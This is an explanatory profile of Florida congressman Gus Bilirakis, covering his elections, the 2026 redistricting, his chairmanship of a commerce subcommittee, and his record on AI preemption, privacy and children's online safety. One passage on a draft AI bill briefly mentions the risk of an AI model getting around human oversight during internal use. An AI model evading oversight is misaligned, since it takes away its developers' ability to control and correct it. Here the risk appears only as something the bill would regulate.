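# Gus Bilirakis: his career and his work on technology and AI law

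## Who is Gus Bilirakis, and how did he reach Congress?

Gus Bilirakis (born 1963) is a Republican from Florida who has served in the US House of Representatives since January 2007. He chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, and will do so until January 2027. Many federal bills on privacy, children's online safety and consumer uses of AI begin in that subcommittee, so its chair has an early say in which bills advance.

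A few congressional terms help in following his work. A committee is a standing group of members with authority over a set of subjects, which for Energy and Commerce include consumer protection, telecommunications, health, energy and interstate commerce. A subcommittee is a smaller panel of the committee's members that usually takes the first look at bills on some of those subjects. The chair, who comes from the majority party, leads the panel, sets its agenda and can block a bill by never scheduling it. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party and often becomes chair when the majority changes. At a markup, members amend a bill and then vote on whether to send it forward.

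The last term is preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. Suppose a state requires chatbots to remind users every hour that they are software, and Congress then passes a law requiring one reminder a day. The state can keep its hourly rule if the federal law is a "floor", which lets states require more than Congress did, but not if it is a "ceiling", which prevents them from doing so.

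### Tarpon Springs and Tallahassee

Bilirakis was born in Gainesville and grew up in Tarpon Springs, a town on the Gulf coast northwest of Tampa with a large Greek-American community. His grandparents were Greek immigrants, and as a boy he worked in his grandfather's bakery. His father, the lawyer Michael Bilirakis, entered politics when Gus was a teenager. In 1982 Michael ran for the newly created 9th congressional district and beat a Democratic state representative, George Sheldon, by about 4,300 votes.

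That was the father's last close race. He took 78% of the vote in 1984 and won ten more times, with no opponent in 1988, 1994, 1998 and 2004. He sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which his son later joined. Gus helped run his father's campaigns.

Gus Bilirakis followed a path fairly similar to his father's. After junior college in St. Petersburg, he earned a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Florida in 1986 and a law degree from Stetson University in 1989. He also interned for President Ronald Reagan. He then took over his father's law practice, which he ran as the Bilirakis Law Group, specialising in probate and estate planning.

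Bilirakis won the District 48 seat in the Florida House of Representatives in 1998, when Sandy Safley, a Clearwater Republican who had held it for ten years, decided not to run again. The district covered most of northern Pinellas County and parts of Pasco and Hillsborough, and most of his later career has centered on those three counties. He served four two-year terms. By most accounts, he chaired panels on crime prevention, on public safety spending, and on economic development, trade and banking. The last panel was the part of his state career closest to the commerce subcommittee he later led in Washington.

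Florida limits state representatives to eight consecutive years in office, so Bilirakis had to leave the state House in 2006, the same year his father's seat in Congress came open.

### The 2006 race for his father's seat

Michael Bilirakis retired after 24 years in Congress, and his son Gus ran to succeed him. Gus Bilirakis defeated the Democrat, former Hillsborough County commissioner Phyllis Busansky, with about 55% of the vote.

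Bilirakis's family name very likely helped him win in 2006. Voters in the 9th district had been choosing a Bilirakis since 1982. He also had the law practice, eight years in the legislature and long experience of his father's campaigns. But his 55% of the vote was well below what his father was used to, and a serious Democratic candidate had entered the race for a seat that had gone uncontested two years earlier. This was partly because 2006 was a bad year for Republicans, who lost control of the US House and fell from 18 seats to 16 in Florida. His name probably helped him win more comfortably than a Republican newcomer would have.

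In office, he voted as a fairly conventional conservative. He opposed the September 2008 bank rescue, signed a pledge not to raise taxes, supported the 2017 tax cuts and favoured repealing the Affordable Care Act, the Obama-era health insurance law. He also joined his party's whip team, the members who round up votes before a bill reaches the floor, and co-chaired the House caucuses on military veterans and on Greek affairs.

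After the redistricting that followed the 2010 census, Bilirakis moved from the 9th district to the 12th, which he has represented since January 2013. For ten years the 12th covered Pasco County and parts of northern Pinellas and Hillsborough. New lines then moved it north into Citrus and Hernando counties, which are solidly Republican, and his elections stopped being competitive. He won 70.4% of the vote in 2022 (Ballotpedia, *Florida's 12th Congressional District election, 2024*). In 2024 he beat the Democrat Rock Aboujaoude by 71.1% to 28.9%, which Bakich (2024), in *Florida's Congressional Incumbents Overwhelmingly Retain Seats*, identified as the largest win among the north and central Florida incumbents.

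At first, the 2026 race looked similar to Bilirakis's earlier ones. In December 2025, Ballotpedia's *Florida's 12th Congressional District election, 2026* listed three forecasters who all put the seat in their safest Republican category. By the end of September 2025, Bilirakis had raised $563,925, while the only declared Democrat, retired CIA officer Christopher Irizarry, had raised $2,491.

### The 2026 redraw

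Then his own party redrew the district. States normally redraw their congressional maps once a decade, after the census, but President Trump had started a round of mid-decade redistricting ahead of the 2026 midterms. Governor Ron DeSantis unveiled a new Florida map on April 27, the legislature passed it on April 29, and DeSantis signed it on May 4. Barrow (2026), in *Florida legislature approves new congressional map intended to boost Republicans in midterms*, described it as an effort to maximise Republicans' advantage. The map changed 21 of the state's 28 districts, according to Jacksonville Today's *Breaking down the changes in Florida's new congressional districts* (2026).

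DeSantis gave other reasons for the map, saying it reflected Florida's population growth and was "race neutral", according to Axios' *How Florida's new congressional districts sliced up Tampa Bay* (2026). The civil rights group Equal Ground Education Fund sued, arguing that the map broke the state constitution's ban on partisan gerrymandering, which voters approved in 2010. A judge declined on May 26 to block the map for that year's elections. The Florida Supreme Court also left it in force for the midterms, Rohrer reported in *Florida Supreme Court keeps new congressional districts in place for 2026 elections* (2026).

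The new map caused trouble for Bilirakis because it was meant to gain Republican seats by spreading Tampa's Democrats across several districts, including his, the 12th. Most of them had lived in the 14th, which reliably elected the Democrat Kathy Castor. The new lines split downtown Tampa among the 12th, 14th and 15th districts so that Democrats would be a minority in each, a technique known as cracking. This required moving Republican voters out of safe districts, and the old 12th had more of them than it needed. Citrus and Hernando counties went to the 15th. The 12th kept part of Pasco and moved south into western Hillsborough, from Shady Hills down to Curtis Hixon Park on the Tampa waterfront. It picked up suburbs such as Carrollwood and Lutz and, as the Miami Herald noted, the Tampa neighbourhood of Seminole Heights.

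The most detailed account of the change is in *Florida House*, a seat-by-seat analysis by Inside Elections, a newsletter that rates congressional races. The newsletter's Baseline index averages the parties' margins in past elections, so R+34 means Republicans typically won the district by 34 points.

| | Old District 12 | New District 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline index | R+34 | R+12 |
| White share of population | 74% | 55% |
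| Hispanic share of population | 15% | 28% |
| Adults with a bachelor's degree | 24% | 34% |

Only 41% of the old district's population stayed in the new one, so after nearly two decades in the House, Bilirakis was seeking votes from many people he had not represented the year before. Trump would have carried the new district by 15 points in 2024 (56.9% to 41.6%; Ellis Insight, 2026) but by only 6 points in 2020. Inside Elections still rated the seat Solid Republican but said it was worth watching in a very good Democratic year.

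Bilirakis said on X that he would run in the new 12th. Kimberly Overman, a Democrat and former Hillsborough County commissioner who had been running in the 15th, also said she would run there. Her home was now in the 12th, and the move gave her a fundraising advantage, according to a Creative Loafing Tampa story first published by the local weekly La Gaceta. She had been trailing another Democrat, Darren McAuley, in fundraising in the 15th, but her only Democratic opponent in the 12th would be Irizarry, who had raised $18,000 to her $127,000.

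McAuley, a former state air surgeon for the Florida Air National Guard, also switched to the 12th District, and Irizarry went to the 15th. McAuley had raised about $684,000 by the end of June, nearly four times Overman's total. A June poll by the Democratic firm Public Policy Polling showed Bilirakis leading McAuley 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error. Overman still beat McAuley in the August 18 primary, by 21,833 votes to 19,626.

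By mid-October, Overman had raised about $280,000 over the whole campaign, against $2.26 million for Bilirakis. Trump endorsed Bilirakis, as did the sheriffs of Hillsborough and Pasco, the two counties that make up the district. Ken Martin, who chairs the Democratic National Committee, backed Overman. The main forecasters rated the race either "solid" or "likely" Republican.

On November 3 Bilirakis won, as Meszaros reported in *Pasco County election results* (2026). The count was:

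| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gus Bilirakis (Republican) | 150,879 | 52.7% |
| Kimberly Overman (Democrat) | 131,468 | 45.9% |
| Branden Scrivener (independent) | 3,790 | 1.3% |

This was a lower share than he had won in his first race, twenty years earlier. His margin had fallen from 42 points in 2024 to just under 7. The new district lines account for most of the drop, because they moved the Baseline index by 22 points. The remaining 13 or so points are close to his party's statewide loss, as the Republican lead in Florida's combined House vote shrank by about 14 points between the two elections. This arithmetic is rough, since an index of past elections is not a forecast and statewide totals depend on who is on the ballot. On these numbers, he did about as well as a Republican incumbent could expect in that district in that year, and there is little sign that voters' views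 of him personally helped or hurt him.

He may also have been lucky that Overman raised little money. In the neighbouring 13th district, which Trump had carried by a similar margin, the Republican Anna Paulina Luna won by fewer than 2,500 votes against Leela Gray, a retired Army general who had raised $2.9 million, about ten times as much as Overman. The districts and candidates differ in other ways, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that the new 12th could be competitive if Democrats spent money there.

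The map's backers had hoped for as many as four extra Republican seats in Florida, but in 2026 the party won 20 of the 28, the same number as in 2024. Bilirakis won his eleventh straight election to Congress, and he will begin the new term in the minority because Democrats took control of the House.

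## How did he come to chair the subcommittee that handles technology?

Bilirakis came to technology law fairly late. In his first six years in Congress, he sat on the committees for veterans' affairs, homeland security and foreign affairs. The first subcommittee he chaired, in 2011 and 2012, dealt with emergency preparedness. He joined the Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2013, six years after his father left it.

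House Republicans treat Energy and Commerce as an "exclusive" committee, whose members generally sit on no other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025). Bilirakis was an exception and kept his seat on Veterans' Affairs. An archived page from his office, *Committee & Leadership Assignments*, lists him in 2015 and 2016 as vice-chairman of Veterans' Affairs and a member of three Energy and Commerce subcommittees: Health, Communications and Technology, and the commerce panel he now chairs.

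### Veterans, health and opioids

For most of the 2010s, he worked more on veterans' issues and health than on technology. He led a task force on veterans for the Republican Policy Committee, which develops the party's positions in the House. He also sponsored the House version of a bill to tighten opioid prescribing at veterans' hospitals, and Congress made it part of a broader addiction law in 2016.

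Bilirakis had opioid work of his own to advertise when he ran for re-election in 2018, but one of his advertisements that October put his name on someone else's law. The text on screen referred to a "Bilirakis INTERDICT Act" while the Pasco County sheriff, Chris Nocco, praised him for giving officers the tools to catch traffickers. The INTERDICT Act pays for equipment that customs officers use to detect fentanyl at the border. Bilirakis was neither its sponsor nor one of its 18 co-sponsors.

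Outside rankings suggest that he was nonetheless an effective legislator. McCool (2023), in *Bilirakis Working to Ensure Privacy for Americans*, listed him as the most effective Florida Republican in the House and the 12th most effective Republican in Congress. McCool did not name the compiler, but the categories look like those of the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a project of the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University. The center scores members on how many bills they sponsor and how far each one gets, and gives substantial bills more weight. If the rankings covered the years just before 2023, they are fairly impressive, since Republicans were then in the minority, which makes it harder to move bills. However, the rankings measure output, and a member can score well with laws that achieve little.

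### From member to chair

The subcommittee has changed its name several times, usually when a new majority or a new committee chair came in. These are the terms in which Bilirakis's role is clearest:

| Years | Name of the subcommittee | House majority | His role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Republican | Member |
| 2021–2022 | Consumer Protection and Commerce | Democratic | Ranking member |
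| 2023–2024 | Innovation, Data, and Commerce | Republican | Chair |
| 2025–2026 | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Republican | Chair |

Bilirakis became the ranking member of the consumer subcommittee in January 2021, replacing Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington state. Rodgers had become the senior Republican on the full Energy and Commerce Committee after Greg Walden of Oregon retired. She announced Bilirakis's appointment on January 21, in a statement The Industry Council reposted as *Rodgers Announces Energy and Commerce Republican Subcommittee Leaders and Republican Roster* (2021).

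After Republicans won the House in 2022, Rodgers became chair of the full committee in January 2023 and made Bilirakis chair of the subcommittee. At his first hearing, on competition with China, he thanked her "for selecting me to Chair this important panel", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee Chair Bilirakis Opening Remarks on Competing with China*. Rodgers left Congress two years later. Her successor, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, kept Bilirakis in the post and restored the panel's old name.

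Who appointed Bilirakis and when is well documented, but the reasons mostly have to be inferred. Under Republican rules, the chair of the full committee writes the procedure for choosing subcommittee chairs, and a majority of the committee's Republicans can amend or reject it. The Congressional Research Service found that in practice both parties look mainly at seniority.

Bilirakis would probably have been given a subcommittee to chair on seniority alone. The committee's 2025 roster ranks him fourth among its 30 Republicans, behind Guthrie, Robert Latta of Ohio and Morgan Griffith of Virginia. The six Republicans directly below Guthrie on the list were the six subcommittee chairs at the start of that year.

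His two years as ranking member are probably the main reason he got this subcommittee in particular, which seniority doesn't explain. He already knew the bills, the staff and the Democrats he would be dealing with, and ranking members often move up this way. His party work on the whip team and the veterans task force may also have helped, but there is no direct evidence that it did. In 2021, Rodgers explained her choice of subcommittee leaders only by saying they were "all uniquely qualified", as quoted in Florida Daily's *Gus Bilirakis to Lead Republicans on House Consumer Protection and Commerce Subcommittee*.

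### What the subcommittee covers

Under House rules, the full committee divides its subjects among its subcommittees. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) give this decision to the majority party's members, so a new majority can rename subcommittees and move subjects between them.

Rodgers set out this subcommittee's share in 2023, in a statement that McCool quoted. It covers:

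- interstate and foreign commerce
- consumer protection
- data security and privacy
- motor vehicle safety
- the regulation of commercial practices
- consumer product safety and liability
- travel, tourism and time (bills on daylight saving go here).

The main regulator of commercial practices is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Other important regulators are the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for cars.

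AI is not on the list, but the subcommittee has authority over it mainly because companies sell AI products to consumers, collect data through them and put them in cars. For example, lying about what a chatbot can do is a deceptive practice, so a bill giving the FTC more power to punish companies for it would go to this subcommittee. Bills on safety standards for self-driving cars, or on whether a company may train a model on its customers' private messages, would also go there. The subcommittee handled bills on memory chips, quantum computing and open-source AI in 2026 as well, probably because the list includes the broad heading of interstate commerce.

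Several other panels have a claim on the subject:

- Energy and Commerce's own Communications and Technology subcommittee handles telecommunications, and in 2015 and 2016 its remit also included privacy and data security.
- The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, and one of its subcommittees has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name.
- The Science, Space, and Technology Committee oversees much of the federal government's AI research.
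- The Oversight Committee has a subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation.

A broad AI bill could therefore need three or four House committee chairs to agree before it reached the Senate, where the Commerce Committee does much of the same work.

### What a chair can and cannot do

A subcommittee chair's main power is to influence which issues get attention. Bilirakis can propose hearings, help choose the witnesses and decide which bills to put forward for a markup. At one markup in 2026, his subcommittee took up twelve bills, including the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, and sent them all to the full committee by voice vote, the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported. Members usually accept a voice vote when nobody wants to demand a recorded one, so most of the bargaining on those bills had probably happened beforehand.

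Many of the limits on Bilirakis's power come from the chair of the full committee, Guthrie, who must approve the date of every hearing and markup. Guthrie and the committee's ranking member, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, can also vote in any of its subcommittees. The full committee can take a bill away from a subcommittee by majority vote, so a subcommittee chair who refuses to schedule a bill can delay it but cannot always kill it. A subcommittee can report a bill only to the full committee, not to the House floor. After that, the bill still needs a place on the House calendar, the Senate's agreement and the president's signature.

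Two privacy bills stalled after the subcommittee approved them. In June 2022, when Bilirakis was ranking member, it approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have set national rules on how companies use personal data. The full committee backed the bill 53–2, but the House never voted on it. At his first hearing as chair, Bilirakis promised to "finish what we started", and in May 2024 his subcommittee approved a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. He had Rodgers's support and his party held a majority in the House, but the next month the full committee cancelled its own markup at the last minute, after House Republican leaders objected to the bill.

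### Working with Jan Schakowsky

Bilirakis has had more success with narrower bills, many of them written with Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat. She chaired the subcommittee in 2021 and 2022 while he was ranking member, and they swapped places in 2023. The two often had similar goals on consumer protection, although Schakowsky is one of the more liberal members of the House.

Their clearest success, the INFORM Consumers Act, came while she was chair. It requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of their high-volume sellers, which makes it harder to sell stolen and counterfeit goods. Bilirakis (2021), in *Opening Statement of Republican Leader Bilirakis*, praised her leadership on the bill and said it would create "a uniform national standard". The bill became law in December 2022, as did his RANSOMWARE Act, which requires the FTC to recommend ways to make the country more resilient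 to ransomware and other cyber-attacks from abroad.

When Schakowsky announced in 2025 that she would retire, Bilirakis paid tribute to her and named two other bills as highlights of their work together (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Bilirakis Delivers Opening Statement at Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*).

One was the TICKET Act, which would require ticket sellers to show the full price upfront, including fees. It would also stop them from selling tickets they do not yet have and require refunds when an event is cancelled. The House passed it by 388–24 in May 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. Bilirakis and Schakowsky reintroduced the bill, and the House passed the new version by 409–15 in April 2025, sending it back to the Senate. By then the FTC had written its own rule requiring upfront prices for live-event tickets, which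 took effect in May 2025. The rule gave buyers the best-known part of the bill, although a later commission could repeal it more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

The other was the FAIR Crash Tests Act, which called for a federal study of crash-test dummies. Engineers designed the standard dummies mainly around the body of an average man, and women are more likely than men to be hurt in comparable crashes. The bill did not pass on its own, but its substance appears to have become law through the 2021 infrastructure act, which ordered the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to study the dummies. The office published its report in 2023 and told the highway safety agency to make a plan for fixing the gaps. Bilirakis had voted against the infrastructure act, as had nearly all House Republicans.

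He said in his tribute that the two of them had secured "better safety precautions for women" with this bill. That description is generous, because the bill calls for a study. The study may well lead to better dummies and then to safer cars, but the agency has to do most of that work.

### Why he loses the chair in January 2027

Bilirakis has to give up the chair because Republicans lost their House majority in November 2026. By November 22, Democrats had won at least 258 of the 435 seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The next day, Keith (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that they were already preparing to take over Energy and Commerce. Bilirakis was re-elected and will stay in the House, but a Democrat will take the chair when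 the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Bilirakis probably can't become this subcommittee's ranking member when he stops being chair, because House Republicans limit how long one person may lead a panel. An outgoing chair could normally expect to get that post, as Schakowsky did in 2023. The 2017 and 2018 rules of the House Republican Conference, the organisation of all the party's House members, included this limit: "No individual shall serve more than three consecutive terms as chair or Ranking Member". The rule covers subcommittees as well as full committees and was still in force in 2025.

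Bilirakis has served one term as ranking member and two as chair. If terms in both posts count toward the same limit, he has used the three he is allowed.

Past practice suggests that terms as ranking member count toward the limit. Virginia Foxx of North Carolina needed a waiver from her party to chair the education committee again in 2023, after one term as its chair and two as its ranking member. Latta, a closer comparison, spent two terms as ranking member of the Communications and Technology subcommittee and one as its chair, then moved to the Energy subcommittee in 2025. His move also suggests that the limit applies to each panel separately, so Bilirakis could become the ranking member of a different subcommittee.

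He could ask for a waiver, but the timing is bad. Political Wire's *Inside the Fierce House GOP War Over Committee Waivers* (2026) reported that three of the 20 Republicans chairing full committees signalled in September that they might seek waivers, the most ever at one time. It also reported that a growing number of their colleagues wanted the party to be stricter about granting them. The party could also change the rule when it organises for the new Congress.

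By early December 2026, there was no sign of an announcement about his next post. He will most likely stay on Energy and Commerce, because when a party's share of a committee shrinks, its most junior members are usually the ones who lose their places. Schakowsky is retiring, so the subcommittee will probably have new leaders in both parties.

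## What has he said and done about AI and state AI laws?

Bilirakis wants Congress to be cautious about regulating AI, and in 2025 he voted for a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. He explained his reasons on May 21 that year, when he chaired a hearing on AI regulation. The full committee had approved the ban a week earlier and the House would pass it the next day, so much of the hearing became an argument about it.

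### His case against heavy regulation

Bilirakis said that long-standing consumer protection laws already apply to AI, so Congress should be careful about adding duties for the companies that build or use it. He said that much of the AI market consists of small start-ups, and that heavy-handed rules could mean "the next great American company never makes it". The United States would then risk losing its lead to China, which he described as close behind.

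Bilirakis cited the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter requirements for AI systems that pose more risk, as an example of what to avoid. He expected it to discourage innovation, as he believed the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law, had done. He said American companies had paid 83% of all GDPR fines and asked whether Europe was targeting them (House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said yes and expected the same under the AI Act. The 83% figure is fairly weak evidence of targeting, because the companies that hold the most data on Europeans are largely American and the maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide revenue.

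Bilirakis's argument about existing law is stronger. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the agency did so without an AI law. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, mentioned the case at the hearing, but she thought general laws were not enough. She objected that they mostly work after the damage, through slow and expensive litigation. She described a system in Arkansas that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people and one in Michigan that falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

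Existing laws also work only if someone enforces them. In a statement that another Democrat read for him, Pallone said the Trump administration was firing technical experts and weakening independent commissions. Bilirakis did not respond to this.

Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, supported the start-up argument. He said large companies have "buildings full of lawyers" to deal with fifty sets of state rules and small ones do not. He also thought the American lead was narrow, with many Chinese models 85% to 90% of the way to the best American ones. But he said having no rules could cause real harm, and he would accept a federal requirement that companies disclose how they train and test their models, as long as it was simple.

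Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, disagreed. She said Europe has few large technology companies mainly because it has done less than the United States to fund research, attract skilled immigrants and make bankruptcy survivable. Bhargava agreed that regulation was only one cause, but he thought it was a real one. He said AI companies his firm backs in Europe had submitted material on three models for audit and waited over a year without really hearing back.

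Kak asked what European law had to do with American state laws. She said about half of the proposed state bills dealt with deepfakes, and Colorado's broader law mostly required disclosures and impact assessments. Heather pointed out that the EU would never let its member countries regulate AI separately. The AI Act is therefore an example of the uniform rules that Bilirakis's party wants, although it is stricter than the party would like.

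Bilirakis was open to some new rules. When Schakowsky called for "smart regulation", he said he couldn't agree more, and he praised the California Republican Jay Obernolte for working on a national framework. Nearly everyone else in the room mentioned the ban on state laws, but he did not, so his votes are a better guide to his position on it.

### The ten-year moratorium

The ban, usually called the moratorium, first appeared in budget text that Guthrie released on May 11, 2025. Under that text, no state or local government could enforce a law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The ban covered existing laws as well as new ones.

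The main exception was for laws that do not single out AI. A state could not have enforced a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when software has screened them, because such a law targets automated decisions. It could still have enforced a ban on racial discrimination in hiring against an employer whose software discriminated.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium in 2024 and defended it as a witness at Bilirakis's hearing. He modeled it on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from imposing certain new taxes on the internet. The comparison is loose because a tax holiday costs a state revenue, while this moratorium would also have suspended protections states had already given their residents.

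Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill so that the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, through a process called reconciliation. The Senate's Byrd rule limits such bills to spending and revenue. Obernolte argued that the moratorium qualified because the same section gave the federal government $500 million to modernise its computer systems with AI, and conflicting state laws would hinder that work.

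The main dispute was over how the moratorium would affect Congress. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said Republicans were "putting the cart before the horse" by blocking state laws before they had a federal framework. Obernolte replied that nobody wanted the ban to last ten years and that it would push everyone to negotiate. He blamed the failure of federal privacy bills on states that had passed their own laws and did not want to give them up. Trahan blamed lobbying by large technology companies instead, and thought the moratorium would make Congress less likely to act. Her argument seems stronger on this point. Companies support federal legislation partly to get rid of state laws, and the moratorium would have blocked those laws without setting any federal rules.

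Pallone tried to remove the moratorium in committee and lost by 24 votes to 29, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Bilirakis was almost certainly one of the 29. The committee had 30 Republicans, and on another amendment to the same part of the bill, the committee's *Roll Call Vote # 12* (2025) lists him as voting no and Neal Dunn of Florida as the only Republican who did not vote.

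House Republicans then narrowed the text slightly. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that they exempted state laws with criminal penalties and limited the ban to AI systems in interstate commerce. The House passed the whole bill 215–214 on May 22, and Bilirakis voted for it.

Senate Republicans tried to save the moratorium by making it a condition for receiving federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Two days later the House passed the Senate's version, and Bilirakis voted for that too. His floor votes are weak evidence of his views on AI because the bill was mainly about taxes, health care and spending. The committee vote is better evidence because it was about the moratorium alone.

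### DeSantis's objection

The idea returned in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. They dropped it the next month. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

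Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was one of the most prominent Republican opponents. He wrote on X in November that stripping states of the power to regulate AI would be "a subsidy to Big Tech". He wanted states to be able to act against apps that prey on children, censorship of political speech, and data centres that strain power and water supplies. In December he proposed AI rules for Florida.

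DeSantis and Bilirakis start from different problems. Bilirakis worries about a start-up that has to follow many different laws and about China overtaking the United States. DeSantis worries about a state that sees its residents being harmed and has to wait for Congress. His objection is hardest to answer when the federal law would put nothing in place of the state laws, as with the moratorium. It has less force against a bill with strong federal protections, although DeSantis also objects to preemption as a matter of self-government. (The preemption of state child-safety laws is a separate fight, over the KIDS Act.)

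### The SECURE Data Act

Bilirakis has made his clearest case for a single national standard in privacy law. On June 3, 2026, his subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce of Pennsylvania had introduced in April. The bill would let people see, correct and delete the personal data that companies hold about them. It would also "largely override existing state privacy laws", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Republicans Schedule Hearing on Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). States would therefore mostly be unable to set stricter rules.

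This matters for AI because companies train models on personal data and use those models to make decisions about people. Kak had told the subcommittee a year earlier that privacy law is the foundation of AI regulation. California's rules on automated decisions, for example, are based on its privacy law, so a federal law that replaced that privacy law would probably undo the rules too.

In his opening statement, published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Bilirakis gave two reasons for supporting the bill. He said that people's privacy now depends on which state they live in, with millions living in states that have no comprehensive privacy law, and that small businesses face a "confusing patchwork" of state requirements.

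The first reason has some force in his own district. Florida passed a privacy law in 2023, but most of it applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so Floridians have fewer rights over their data than Californians. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would fix this without taking anything away from Californians. Only the second reason, the burden on businesses, supports a ceiling that stops states from going further. Whether a ceiling is worth accepting depends on how strong the federal rules are, and the bill ran into trouble on that point.

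Businesses liked the SECURE Data Act, and Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce endorsed its uniform national standard in a statement for the record (2026). Consumer advocates thought the bill too lenient on companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies, Advocates Wrestle Over National Data Privacy Standard* (2026). Democrats on the subcommittee strongly opposed it. LaCasse noted in *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress* that Republicans had written the bill without Democrats, unlike the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024, and that it had no Senate counterpart.

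That is a big change from the 2022 bill, which had almost unanimous support in committee. Bilirakis has blamed both parties for the earlier failures. At the May 2025 hearing, he reminded Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, that Democratic leaders had blocked the 2022 bill, and he called for the two sides to move forward together. They did not do so on the SECURE Data Act, although Bilirakis said at its hearing that he wanted to work with Democrats on it.

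After the June hearing, the bill still needed votes in the subcommittee, the full committee and both chambers. If it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to introduce it again. A Democratic House is very unlikely to pass it in its original form.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The day after the privacy hearing, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill together, a year after they had argued over the moratorium. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described what would replace the overridden laws.

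The draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover how a company secures its unreleased models and the danger of a model getting around human oversight while the company uses it internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

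The draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the draft would also "federalize" the safety laws for advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

This answers the main complaint about the moratorium, that it offered nothing in exchange, but safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the proposal would turn today's minimum protections into a federal maximum just as new harms were emerging. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states.

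Bilirakis's position on the draft is unclear. He was not among the six members who released it, but this means little, because he was not an original co-sponsor of the SECURE Data Act either, according to the list that Langworthy Watch (2026) quoted from the bill. He praised Obernolte's work a year before the draft, so that praise does not show that he supports its terms. The revenue threshold would spare the small start-ups he worries about, but some of the larger companies would face much heavier duties than under existing consumer law.

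Obernolte and Trahan planned to revise the draft before formally introducing it. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, but that regulation might not come quickly.

### Chips, China and the dangers of AI

Bilirakis also wants to help American companies compete, as his hearings on technology and trade show. At a semiconductor hearing, he said AI was responsible for more than half of the industry's revenue and warned that China was using state subsidies to catch up. He also said that American chip-making capacity had "declined over 25 percent since 1990", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He probably meant the US share of world capacity, which the Semiconductor Industry Association says fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, a drop of 25 percentage points. The share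 fell largely because other countries built factories faster.

On June 30, 2026, Bilirakis held a hearing on bills to strengthen supply chains, manufacturing and research. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Bilirakis Delivers Opening Statement at CMT Hearing* (2026), he said a shortage of memory chips was hurting industries from broadband to cars. He named AI, quantum computing, robotics and biomanufacturing as fields where rivals were investing heavily, and promised to move the bills quickly.

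None of his opening statements at these hearings, or at the ones on AI and privacy, mentions the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI or that it could cause a catastrophe. The closest he came was in May 2025, when he said AI "can be weaponized when it is in the wrong hands", which is about people misusing it. At the semiconductor hearing, he used the word "catastrophic" to describe what losing ground to China could do to American leadership in AI.

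A few opening statements cannot show that he dismisses the larger dangers, and chips and privacy are different subjects from those dangers. Leaving them out matters more at the May 2025 hearing, because how strictly to regulate AI depends partly on how bad the worst outcomes could be. He discussed the risks of regulating too much at some length there and said much less about the risks of regulating too little.

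## What has he done about children's safety online?

Since April 2024, Bilirakis has led the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill on online platforms' duties to minors. The House passed a heavily revised version in June 2026 as part of a package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act).

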